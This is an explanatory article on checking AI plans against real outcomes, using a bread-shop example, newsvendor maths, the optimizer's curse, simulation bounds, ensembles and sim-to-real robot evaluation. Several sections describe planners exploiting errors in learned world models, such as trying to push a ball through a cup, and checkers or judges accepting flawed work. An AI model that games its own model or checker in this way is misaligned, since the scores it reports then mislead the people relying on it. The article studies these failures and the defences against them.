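# Testing AI Systems' Plans Against Real-World Outcomes and Limited Resources

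## Plans, predictions and outcomes

Testing an AI system's plan means finding out whether the plan works when someone carries it out with the money, stock and time available. AI systems now produce forecasts, budgets and schedules that read well, but good writing is weak evidence that a plan will work. A plan that the system rates as sound can still lose money. Researchers check for this in several ways, including running simulations, scoring forecasts after the event, conducting field trials and letting a system trade with real money. All of these methods compare what the system expected with what happened.

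The example of an AI system ordering bread for a shop shows how the comparison works and where it goes wrong. The system forecasts that customers will want 40 loaves tomorrow, buys 40 at $1 each, prices them at $3 and expects a profit of $80. Customers want only 30, so the shop takes in $90. After subtracting the $40 spent on bread, it has a profit of $50 and ten loaves left over that it can't sell later.

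### The loop

That day the system made a prediction, chose an action, carried it out and observed a result. If it orders differently tomorrow, it completes the loop by revising its plan.

Robots run the same loop faster than the shop, which gets one correction a day. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call the loop "see, think, act". A robot turns sensor readings into an estimate of its situation, decides what to do and moves, and the movement changes what its sensors pick up next. When the readings differ from what the plan led it to expect, it changes the plan. In practice, several such loops run at once. On the drone they describe, the 3D map updates about twice a second, the path planner runs about ten times a second and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second.

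Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an *agent* that keeps an internal state z, a running summary of its situation. A *policy* π maps that state to an action, a = π(z). The environment sends back an observation o, and the agent computes its next state from the old state, the action and the observation. In the shop, z is the system's current estimate of demand, a is the order for 40 loaves, and o is the 30 sales. Today "agent" usually means something narrower, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, often through software tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

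An agent's observations seldom show the full state of its environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) models this with a standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the agent has to infer it from partial readings. In the shop, the hidden state is what people wanted, since the till records only what they bought.

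### Forecast, world model, plan and policy

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, such as that customers will want 40 loaves. Its error is the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, which is 10 loaves in this example.

A *world model* predicts what will happen next if the system takes a given action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists three properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictive model, including that the prediction depends on the action and that the model can predict many steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input. Suppose the shop's model predicts demand of 30 loaves at $3 and 40 loaves at $2.50. With 40 loaves already on the shelf, the model predicts that the price cut will raise profit from $50 to $60. If demand in fact stays at 30, the shop makes $35. The model was accurate at $3, the only price the shop had ever charged,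 so years of sales would not have exposed its error at $2.50. A planner that searches for the most profitable action is likely to choose one whose profit the model overestimates in this way.

The Physical Intelligence Team admit that usage of the term "world model" is unsettled. They also warn that a system can generate strikingly realistic video of the future and still be unreliable for control, because it loses track of hidden conditions or of what causes what. A *simulator* is a program, hand-built or learned, that stands in for the real environment; *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats a learned simulator as a world model that a user can run repeatedly. Correcting a world model against real outcomes keeps it accurate. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton, imagines a health assistant whose model predicts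 how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a gym. The assistant then updates the model as the real readings come in.

A *plan* is a chosen course of action, and it can be wrong in more ways than a forecast can. In hindsight, the order for 40 loaves earned $10 less than the $60 an order for 30 would have earned. The size of such a loss depends on the direction of the forecast error as well as its size. If customers had wanted 50 loaves, the forecast would again have missed by ten, but the shop would have given up $20 in profit, because each missing loaf costs it $2 and each unsold loaf costs it $1.

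A good forecast can lead to a bad plan. If demand is equally likely to be 30 or 40, the correct average forecast is 35, but ordering 35 earns $62.50 on average, compared with $65 for ordering 40.

The shop also could not have paid for 40 loaves with the $35 in its till, and anyone could have checked this before customers arrived.

A *policy* is a plan in the form of a rule that maps each situation to an action. Gammelli and colleagues compare a policy with a fixed list of moves, using the example of a robot crossing a grid of squares. In still air, both take the robot along the same path to the goal. If a gust pushes it off the path, a robot following the fixed list makes the remaining moves anyway and misses the goal, while a robot following the policy has a move for the square where it landed. The policy takes more computation, so engineers often work out one good path first and add a simpler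 rule that steers the robot back to it. In the shop example, "Order 40 every day" is a fixed list. "Order whatever sold yesterday" is a policy, and its flaw appears only in situations that a single day's trading may never produce.

### Bad days and empty shelves

Ordering 40 may have been the right decision even though it did $10 worse than the best order in hindsight. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must buy stock before knowing demand, and they judge an order by its average cost over the days that could have occurred. An extra loaf costs $1 and brings in $3 if it sells, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of selling it is better than one in three. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) gives the general rule. If c_u is the cost of being one unit short and c_o is the cost of having one too many, the best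 order is the quantity that covers demand with probability c_u / (c_u + c_o). At the shop's prices, c_u is $2 in lost profit and c_o is the $1 spent on an unsold loaf, so the best order covers demand with probability 2 / (2 + 1), or on two days in three.

Suppose customers want 40 loaves on two days in five and 30 on the others. Ordering 40 earns $62 a day on average and ordering 30 earns $60, so 40 is the better plan. But ordering 30 would have earned more on three days in five, so a shopkeeper who drops the better plan after one bad day is more likely than not to drop it on the first day. A week or a month of trading is also too short to show which plan is better. On any given day, ordering 40 earns either $20 more or $10 less than ordering 30. With swings of that size, it takes about 216 days for the average advantage of $2 to be two standard errors above zero, even if demand never drifts.

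More days of data will not fix the other problem, which is that sales do not show demand above the stock level. If the shop had stocked 20 loaves, it would have sold all 20 and made $40. Its books would show a forecast of 20, sales of 20 and no error. But customers wanted 30, and an order for 30 would have made $60. The order for 20 would have fallen short of that by twice as much as the order for 40 did, and the shop would never have found out. Statisticians call such data *censored* because recorded sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) notes the same problem in online flash sales and in supply chains for perishable goods.

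The policy of ordering whatever sold yesterday fails because its feedback is censored. Sales can never exceed the order, so the order can never rise, and one slow day lowers it permanently.

Kumar and Mouchtaki worked out how much damage censoring does when a shop must choose its order from old sales records. They measured each method by its worst-case regret, meaning the average extra cost compared with the best possible order, under the pattern of demand that is worst for that method. If past stock never rose above some fixed level, more records of the same kind cannot remove that regret, because two patterns of demand that differ only above the stock level produce identical sales. Without fresh experiments, the performance of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that uses a correction from survival statistics, levelled off after a few dozen observations. With 50 observations,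 replacing one of them with a day of deliberately high stock cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

These guarantees are calculated for unfavourable demand, and a shop with ordinary customers might gain less. The bread example still agrees with the direction of the result. Ordering 40 loaves when customers wanted 30 left 10 unsold, but it earned $10 more than ordering 20 and selling out would have, and it revealed the true demand.

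### Four kinds of feedback

Sales figures are *outcome feedback*, information about what happened after the shop acted. Developers of AI systems often cannot wait for this feedback or cannot afford it, so they use one of three substitutes.

| Feedback | In the shop | Cost | Delay | Noise | Closeness to the result one wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | A baker or a language model reads the order and scores it | A fee or some computing time | Seconds to days | Judges disagree, and may share biases | Limited by what the judge can foresee |
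| Automatic checker | A program compares the $40 bill with the cash in the till | Almost nothing | Almost none | None | Exact on the property it checks, no information on the rest |
| Simulated result | A program runs the order against invented customers | Building the simulator, then computing time | Seconds to hours | Falls with more runs | As good as the simulator |
| Outcome feedback | Thirty loaves sold, $50 earned | Real money and stock | A day here, years elsewhere | Often high | Closest, if the measure is right and the wait long enough |

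Silver and Sutton object to ratings made before the consequences are known. An expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying an outcome, even though both are giving an opinion. They argue that training on prejudgements limits a system because it cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. Their essay offers no experiment to support this, and the argument is weaker wherever a good plan is easier to recognise than to invent. It seems about right for ordering bread, since the baker does not know tomorrow's demand either.

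Language models now do much of the rating. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that one such judge, tested on 296 completed runs by software agents, agreed with human labels 90% of the time on English tasks and 89% on Chinese ones. That judge had the full record of each run, which made its job easier than scoring a plan in advance. The remaining errors are also not random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges are sensitive to the position of an answer and the wording of their instructions. *C-World* (2026), which describes a system for building practice environments for agents, takes a majority vote of three models, but voting cannot remove errors that all three share.

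An automatic checker avoids the disagreement. Typically, it runs tests that a piece of code must pass or compares a mathematical answer with the known one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that the score is instant, nearly free and the same every time, but the task has to be one that a program can check. Even then, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a checker can accept work that misses the intended requirement. The shop's cash check would rightly reject an order for 40 loaves with $35 in the till, but it would accept an order for no loaves as well as an order for 35.

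A simulated result is closer to an outcome, because the simulator runs something like a day's trading and produces a profit figure. But if the programmer assumed that customers want 40 loaves, the simulator will return a profit of $80 in each of ten thousand runs, and that agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right. Silver and Sutton list measurements from a materials simulator, along with exam results and carbon dioxide readings, as signals grounded in the environment. This is generous, given that they also say agents trained on simulated games never progressed to open-ended problems in reality.

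The outcome people care about may arrive too late to use as feedback, so they measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for it. For a shop owner who wants to still be trading in five years, the day's profit is a proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The typical problem is to use seven days of clicks and visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later. The short test usually gets the direction right. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases, though two months is still fairly short. A short test can also mislead, as it did when Facebook switched off some of the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait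 and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effect. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. The experts concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment, and that few platforms have run enough of them to know which short-term measures to trust.

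## How a planner exploits errors in its own model

The bread shop's world model overrated the price cut to $2.50, and a planner using it would have chosen that cut. This kind of mistake becomes more likely as a planner compares more actions, because each one is another chance for a large overestimate to rank first.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth 0. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average, even though the plan is worth 0. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased.

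*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof. If A is the plan with the highest estimate and B is the plan that is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's estimate exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. B's excess averages zero, because B is the best plan whatever the estimates are. A's excess therefore averages zero or more.

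The average disappointment grows with the number of plans, but more and more slowly. It is 0.85 with three plans, 1.54 with ten, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. It is smaller when the plans differ in true value, because the planner is then more likely to pick the plan that is actually best. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this average, but Smith and Winkler (2007) raised it to 0.54 in a correction after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

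An error does less harm when it affects every plan equally. If a model overestimates the profit from every price by $10, the best price still looks best. Search selects for errors that differ between plans, such as a wrong guess about the profit from one unfamiliar price.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis, and to pull noisier estimates more strongly. If the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation, the correction halves every estimate, so a plan that looks worth 2.5 counts as 1.25. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probabilities for the true values and the errors, and asks where anyone would get them. There may be no good way to get them for a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

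### Searching inside a learned model

Planning with a learned world model usually goes as follows.

1. Engineers record many steps of behaviour. Each record holds a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. They train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and the action.
3. When a decision is due, the planner generates a batch of candidate action sequences.
4. It runs each sequence through the network, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, and adds up the predicted rewards.
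5. It generates new candidates close to the highest scorers and scores those too, often for several rounds.
6. It carries out the first action of the winning sequence, observes the real state that results and returns to step 3.

A planner can compare many possible sequences of actions before each action it takes. TD-MPC2, a widely used system, scores 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, which *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) counts as 9,216 uses of the model per action.

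In the example of the 100 plans, the errors were drawn at random each time, but a world model's errors recur in the same situations, mostly ones that the training records seldom covered. If the model overestimates the outcome in one of these situations, each round of step 5 moves the candidates closer to it. A search for something better than past behaviour has to go beyond what the records cover, so it is likely to end up where the model is least accurate.

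### Compounding error and the simulation lemma

Step 4 adds another problem, because after the first step the network predicts from its own predictions. If it has a 1% chance of a wrong prediction at each step, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one in 50 steps. After a wrong prediction, the network is working from a state that the real system never reached. If the training records contain nothing like that state, the next prediction may be even worse. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

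If each step of a plan gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the model has a chance δ of making an error at each step, then the chance that the simulated run has left the real path by step t is about tδ. The predicted reward for that step can therefore be off by about tδ on average. Over H steps, the error in the plan's predicted total reward can reach about δH²/2, so doubling the plan's length can quadruple the error.

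The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, makes this precise. It deals with discounted rewards, where a reward that comes one step later counts only γ times as much, with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. The quantity h = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter: 10 when γ is 0.9, and 100 when γ is 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, h is also the most that any policy can earn. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the sharpest version, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. In that version, the model's value for a given policy can differ from the true value by at most

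B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The fraction is the reward a policy would collect if it received the full reward at every step but had a probability δ each time of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. For small errors, B is close to δh², so it still grows with the square of h.

The lemma covers one policy at a time, whereas a planner compares many and may pick the one that its model misjudges most. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that allows for this. It applies to a model that stores a separate estimate for every action in every state, each based on n observations. With probability 1 − p, choosing the model's favourite policy costs no more than

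2Rh² √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / p) / 2n )

compared with the best policy on the planner's list. R is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies on the list. The |Π| reflects the optimizer's curse: a longer list allows a larger loss, and the growth is slow, as it was with the 100 plans. The h² comes from compounding error. More data helps only through the square root of n, so a planner that doubles its horizon needs 16 times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

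### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) measured how much reward a planner loses by relying on a learned model. They used five simulated bodies: a cart with a pole, a finger that spins an object, a cup with a ball on a string, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each body, they trained neural networks on 500 recorded episodes and gave them to a planner to use as its model. They then ran the same planner with the simulator itself as the model. The simulator's predictions were always correct, so any difference in reward came from the learned model.

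On four of the five bodies, the planner with the learned model earned only slightly less. The researchers also tested for exploitation directly by comparing the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the true model but often did with the learned models, although on those four bodies the most common difference was zero. On the humanoid, it overestimated its reward at nearly every time step. It had found movements that, according to the model, let the humanoid float in mid-air, and none of the learned models was good enough to control the humanoid.

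The planner often tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model had learned that balls bounce off cups, and it predicted the collision when the researchers ran action sequences through it without planning. But the planner's search found a sequence for which the model predicted no collision, an error that a test on ordinary movements would have missed.

Prediction error was a poor guide to which models were good for planning. When the researchers trained models to predict further ahead, the error kept falling, but beyond a certain prediction length the planner got less reward on the finger and cup tasks. The cup task needed a model with coarse time steps, whose squared error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. Errors in exactly where the ball goes after a bounce matter little, as long as the model never predicts that the ball will pass through the cup.

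"Reality" in this study was itself a simulator, so the results leave out the sim-to-real gap that a physical robot would add.

### Reversed rankings

The cup example shows that one kind of model was exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) examines whether any imperfect model can avoid being exploited, and its answer is close to no.

The paper's definition of *model exploitation* depends on how policies rank. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in reality, and J′(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if, for some policies π and π′, J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π). The bread shop has such a pair. Keeping the price at $3 earns $50 and cutting it earns $35, but the model predicts $50 for keeping it and $60 for cutting it. An error, large or small, makes the model exploitable only if it reverses the ranking of two policies.

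The main theorem is that a model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the real one must reverse the order of at least one pair, provided two conditions hold. First, policies must differ in value, both in the model and in reality. Second, the planner's options must include an "open" set, meaning some policy together with every slight adjustment to its action probabilities. The theorem also holds when the planner may choose only among policies that come close to the best, so restricting it to sensible policies does not prevent the reversal.

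The idea behind the proof is geometric. For any policy, one direction of small change to its action probabilities raises the real reward fastest, and one raises the predicted reward fastest. If the two directions differ at all, some small change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, which gives a reversed pair. Reversed pairs can be avoided only if the directions coincide everywhere, and the two rankings are then provably identical.

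The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that sees the full state. Neither condition holds exactly for robots or shops. The theorem also assumes that the world works the same way whatever policy the agent adopts, but customers may change their habits when a shop changes its prices, a problem economists discuss as the Lucas critique. Nor does the theorem cover a planner that picks from a short fixed list of policies. Some such lists are safe, but the authors know of no general test for identifying them.

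The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, not that every exploitation is large. The proof works even with arbitrarily small adjustments. The two policies might differ by a fraction of a cent, and the planner might never choose either of them. Its authors think that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety.

### How far ahead a model is safe

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε, in the same units as total reward. A reversal counts only if the real gap between the two policies and the predicted gap are both larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no reversal of that size is possible as long as the effective horizon h is no longer than the *safe horizon*

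H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the model's largest single-step error over all states and actions. The error for a given state and action is half the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The value of δ is 0 for a perfect model, and 1 if there is some state and action for which the model assigns zero probability to every next state that can really occur.

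The formula follows from the simulation lemma. A reversal with both gaps above ε can occur only if the model's errors in valuing the two policies total more than 2ε, and the lemma bounds each error by B. Such a reversal is therefore impossible if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

If ε = 1, which is one step's full reward, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is then safe for 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps.

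The paper's worst case shows what happens beyond that limit. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and offers two actions. One action always stays there, while the other has a 1% chance of moving to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The model swaps the two actions, so δ is 0.01, and a planner that trusts it chooses the risky action. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the planner loses 1. With a horizon of 100, they are worth 100 and about 50, so the same 1% error loses about half the reward.

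The guarantee only excludes reversals in which both gaps exceed ε. If the model ranks the worse policy slightly higher, the real loss can still be anything up to 2ε, by the same lemma. A single bad prediction can also make δ large. If a model predicts that a ball will pass through a cup where a real ball would certainly bounce, δ is 1 and the safe horizon at ε = 1 is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Outside small test problems, nobody can measure δ, because that would require knowing the true probabilities everywhere. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding how accuracy and horizon trade off than for certifying a particular planner.

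### Looking less far ahead, and looking again

Since errors grow with the length of a simulated run, the simplest remedy is to keep the runs short. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on this, using random test problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor γ of 0.99. They learned models from 5 to 50 short runs and then planned with various values of γ. In the real problem, intermediate values worked better than either the true γ or planning for the immediate reward alone, and the best value rose with more data.

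A planner with a short horizon ignores any rewards that come after it. In the worst case, cutting the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 gives up 90 of a possible 100 units of reward. A shop that plans one day ahead would never give away samples to win regular customers. Many current planners compensate by adding a learned estimate of all later rewards at the end of each short run. Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC, for example, adds one after simulating three steps. These estimates can also be wrong, and Spieler and Behnke cite evidence from 2026 that TD-MPC2's are too high. The planner may then exploit errors in the estimate instead of errors in the simulated steps.

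Replanning after every action, as in step 6 above, also limits the damage. The planner discards the rest of its plan and starts again from the state it actually observes, so drift in the simulated run does not build up in the real one. This takes more computing time, which Dream-MPC reduces by taking five candidate sequences from an already trained policy and improving each by following the slope of the predicted reward. It uses the model 15 times per action, compared with 9,216 times for TD-MPC2's planner. Spieler and Behnke report that, on 24 simulated control tasks, Dream-MPC can outperform planners that rely on mass sampling, and that it does best when the starting policy is already strong.

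But replanning doesn't correct the model. If the model overrates an action now, it will still overrate it after the next observation. Some first actions are also impossible to undo. Lutter and colleagues' planner revised its plan for the humanoid 50 times a second and still failed.

### Several models and a penalty for doubt

A planner can also try to detect where its model is unreliable. The usual method is to train several networks on the same records from different random starting points, known as an *ensemble*, and see where they disagree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, measure the disagreement as a variance:

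u = Σ (prediction of network i − average prediction)² / (N − 1)

where N is the number of networks. Suppose the bread shop trains five models. At $3, where it has years of sales, they predict demand of 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31, and u is 0.5. At $2.50 they predict 29, 31, 36, 40 and 44, and u is 38.5.

Even averaging the five predicted profits changes the decision. With 40 loaves on the shelf, the average is $50 at a price of $3 and $48 at $2.50, so the shop keeps the price at $3. It would have cut the price if it had relied only on the model that predicted 40 sales. An action needs a high predicted profit from most of the networks to be chosen, and an error that only one of them makes has less effect.

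In experiments by Lutter and colleagues, ensembles doubled the reward on the cup task for one type of network and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks the planner could do. Using more than five networks brought only marginal gains, while the amount of computation rose in proportion to the number of networks. The planner still tried to push the ball through the cup, and the researchers concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. Networks trained on the same records can make the same mistake. If all five of the shop's models had predicted 40 sales at $2.50, u would have been zero and the shop would have cut its price.

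*Pessimistic planning* subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each plan's score. The score becomes the sum over steps of predicted reward − α·u, where u is the disagreement. Choosing α is hard because the planner still exploits the model if α is too small and never departs from past behaviour if it is too large. Dream-MPC bases its penalty on the spread of several estimates of future reward, multiplied by their average, so that one setting can serve all of its tasks. If that average is negative, as in a task scored in losses, the formula would reward disagreement. The paper's main comparison changes the search method and adds the penalty at the same time, so it does not show how much the penalty contributed.

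Pessimism can also rule out a good plan when the model is right. If customers really would buy 40 loaves at $2.50, a shop that penalises unfamiliar prices will keep charging $3 and never find out. Like the shop that stocks 20 loaves and sells them all, it sees no error.

### Collecting data where the planner goes

The most direct remedy is to try the action the planner chooses and add the result to the training records. The shop could charge $2.50 for one day. If demand stays at 30, it earns $15 less than it would at $3, but the records then include a real observation at the price where the model was wrong. One trial may not be enough, because the planner will search the corrected model again and may find another error.

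COPlanner combines this with pessimism by using the disagreement u twice. When the agent practises inside its model, the planner subtracts u, which keeps the agent where the model is reliable. When the agent acts in the real environment, the planner adds u, which steers the agent towards actions that look rewarding and on which the networks disagree. Wang and colleagues reported gains of 16.9% and 32.8% over earlier methods on two sets of simulated control tasks, and 9.6% on tasks where the agent worked from images. Shared mistakes remain a problem here too, because seeking disagreement won't steer the agent towards places where all the networks are wrong in the same way.

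Selling bread cheaply for a day is a low-risk way to test a model, but causing a near-crash in a self-driving car is not, and records of such situations may be sparse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model without new trials. The method generates pairs of simulated runs, mostly from states where an ensemble of models gives differing predictions, and a person picks the run that looks more physically realistic. Training then makes the chosen run more probable under the model. The person judges realism rather than success because someone judging success might prefer a run that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

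The method worked in small test environments. For mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the pairs came from randomly chosen states. But each comparison carries little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match training on 1,000 observed moves. A program that knew the true rules also labelled the pairs, whereas human annotators would make mistakes.

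The maze experiments also measured prediction accuracy and disagreement, even though the cup example had already shown that a more accurate model is not always better for planning. A maze model that predicts 97% of moves correctly may still allow the planner to choose a route through a wall.

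## What a simulation can and cannot show

A simulator is usually better at identifying the best of several plans than at predicting how well that plan will do. The reliability of either result depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world, which engineers check by running the same plans in both.

### Why engineers use simulators

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error may need tens of millions of data samples, which could take months to collect on a real machine. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports training a four-legged robot in simulation in two to three hours. A simulator runs much faster than real time, can run many copies of the robot at once, and puts each copy back on its feet after a fall. A person has to pick up a real robot when it falls, and repeated falls soon damage the hardware.

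*X2Real* (2026) notes that makers of general-purpose robots want to compare many versions of a policy but have a limited number of robots and rooms for testing. Some tests are too dangerous to run in the real world, such as finding out what a robot does with broken glass near a person. A simulator can also repeat a starting position exactly, so no policy scores higher because its starts were easier.

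### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between performance in a simulator and performance in the world. It comes partly from wrong parameters, such as a simulated floor with more grip than the real one, and partly from effects the simulator leaves out. After many experiments with legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that their own gap came mainly from modelling the motors inaccurately and leaving out the delay between sensing and acting. Once they modelled both, running gaits learned in simulation worked on the real robot without any real-world training data. They add that researchers disagree about which errors matter most in general.

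People are harder to model than motors. After finding the bread shop's shelves empty, a real customer may go elsewhere, but a simulated one may still return every morning.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

If the simulator's equations are right but some of the numbers in them are wrong, engineers can estimate those numbers from real measurements. They call this *system identification*.

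1. They list the quantities that the simulator needs and nobody knows exactly, such as the mass of a block and the friction under it.
2. They make the real robot carry out some movements, and record the commands and the sensor readings.
3. They give the simulator the same commands.
4. They add up the squared differences between the real and simulated readings.
5. They change the unknown quantities until that sum is as small as possible.
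6. They compare the simulator with real movements that they left out of step 5.

Suppose a robot pushes a block with a force of 10 newtons and the block accelerates at 3 m/s². In the simulator, acceleration is the force divided by the mass, minus a constant for friction. A mass of 2 kg and a friction constant of 2 fit the measurement, because 10/2 − 2 = 3. A mass of 2.5 kg and a constant of 1 fit equally well, because 10/2.5 − 1 = 3. A harder push can distinguish the two pairs, because at 20 newtons the first predicts 8 m/s² and the second predicts 7 m/s².

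If the block accelerates at 8, a third push at 15 newtons should give 5.5. If the result is clearly different, no choice of mass and friction will fix the simulator, because its equation leaves something out. Step 6 matters because a simulator with enough adjustable numbers can match the movements used to fit it and still be wrong about the next one.

### Training on many simulated worlds

Engineers who do not know the right values can also train a policy to cope with a range of them, a method called *domain randomisation*.

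1. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as a mass between 1.5 and 3 kg and a delay between 0 and 50 milliseconds.
2. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a value at random from every range.
3. The policy acts without receiving those values.
4. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all the runs.
5. The engineers try the policy on the real robot.

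A policy that works only for a 2 kg block scores badly in step 4, so training favours one that also handles lighter and heavier blocks. The ranges can also cover lighting and surface textures. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping system that combined randomised simulated images with a network that converted real camera images into the simulator's style. Without any real training data, it succeeded in 70% of real grasps. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%, a rate that had previously required more than 500,000.

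With this method, a policy may do less well in any one place because it must work everywhere. A robot trained on every surface from ice to rubber may learn to shuffle on all of them. Ibarz and colleagues found that larger networks often reduce this loss. Randomising the listed quantities, such as mass, also gives no direct practice with an effect that the simulator lacks, such as delay.

### How to test a simulator

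To test a simulator, researchers run the same policies from the same starting positions in the simulator and in reality, then compare success rates. Suppose four policies score as follows.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| B | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| D | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Average | 75% | 47.5% | 27.5 points |

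The simulator's success rates are 27.5 percentage points too high on average, but it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, reversing only C and D. A developer could therefore use it to choose the best of the four, A. But if a factory needed 80% success, it would accept A and B based on the simulation, and neither reaches 80% in the real world.

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is the *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, and here it is 0.8. It ignores any constant error, so a simulator that was exactly 27.5 points too high for every policy would still have a correlation of 1.

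The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how large a simulator's ranking errors are in terms of real success rates. For each policy, it uses the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these differences, so lower is better. The difference is 0 for both A and B and 0.05 for both C and D, which gives an MMRV of 0.025.

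Adding a very bad policy to a test can raise the correlation without making the simulator more accurate. If a fifth policy fails every time both in the simulator and in reality, adding it to the table raises the correlation from 0.8 to 0.98, but the simulator still ranks C and D wrongly. Mixing finished policies with half-trained ones raises the correlation in the same way.

The real scores are uncertain as well. If each came from 20 trials, chance could easily explain the order of C and D. Each policy would need about 780 trials for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors.

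### Simulated and real robots, 2025 to 2026

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports one of the larger comparisons. The team further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video, on robot recordings. Given pictures from four cameras and the robot's next movements, the model generates the pictures that should follow. The policy uses those pictures to choose its next movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

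The team compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled or in another language, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. However, this simulator underestimated real success, while the one in the table overestimated it.

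The team also tested conditions unlike the training data. They edited the starting pictures to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would lower performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though the correlation is rough because there were only a handful of conditions. The simulator also did not separate the policies well on unfamiliar objects, because all of them did badly.

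In one simulated run, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both failures with props. These cases show that a simulator can find real dangers, but not how many it misses. Some generated videos were physically wrong, including one in which an object appeared from nowhere as the gripper touched something else. The videos also last only eight seconds, which is too short for most household jobs.

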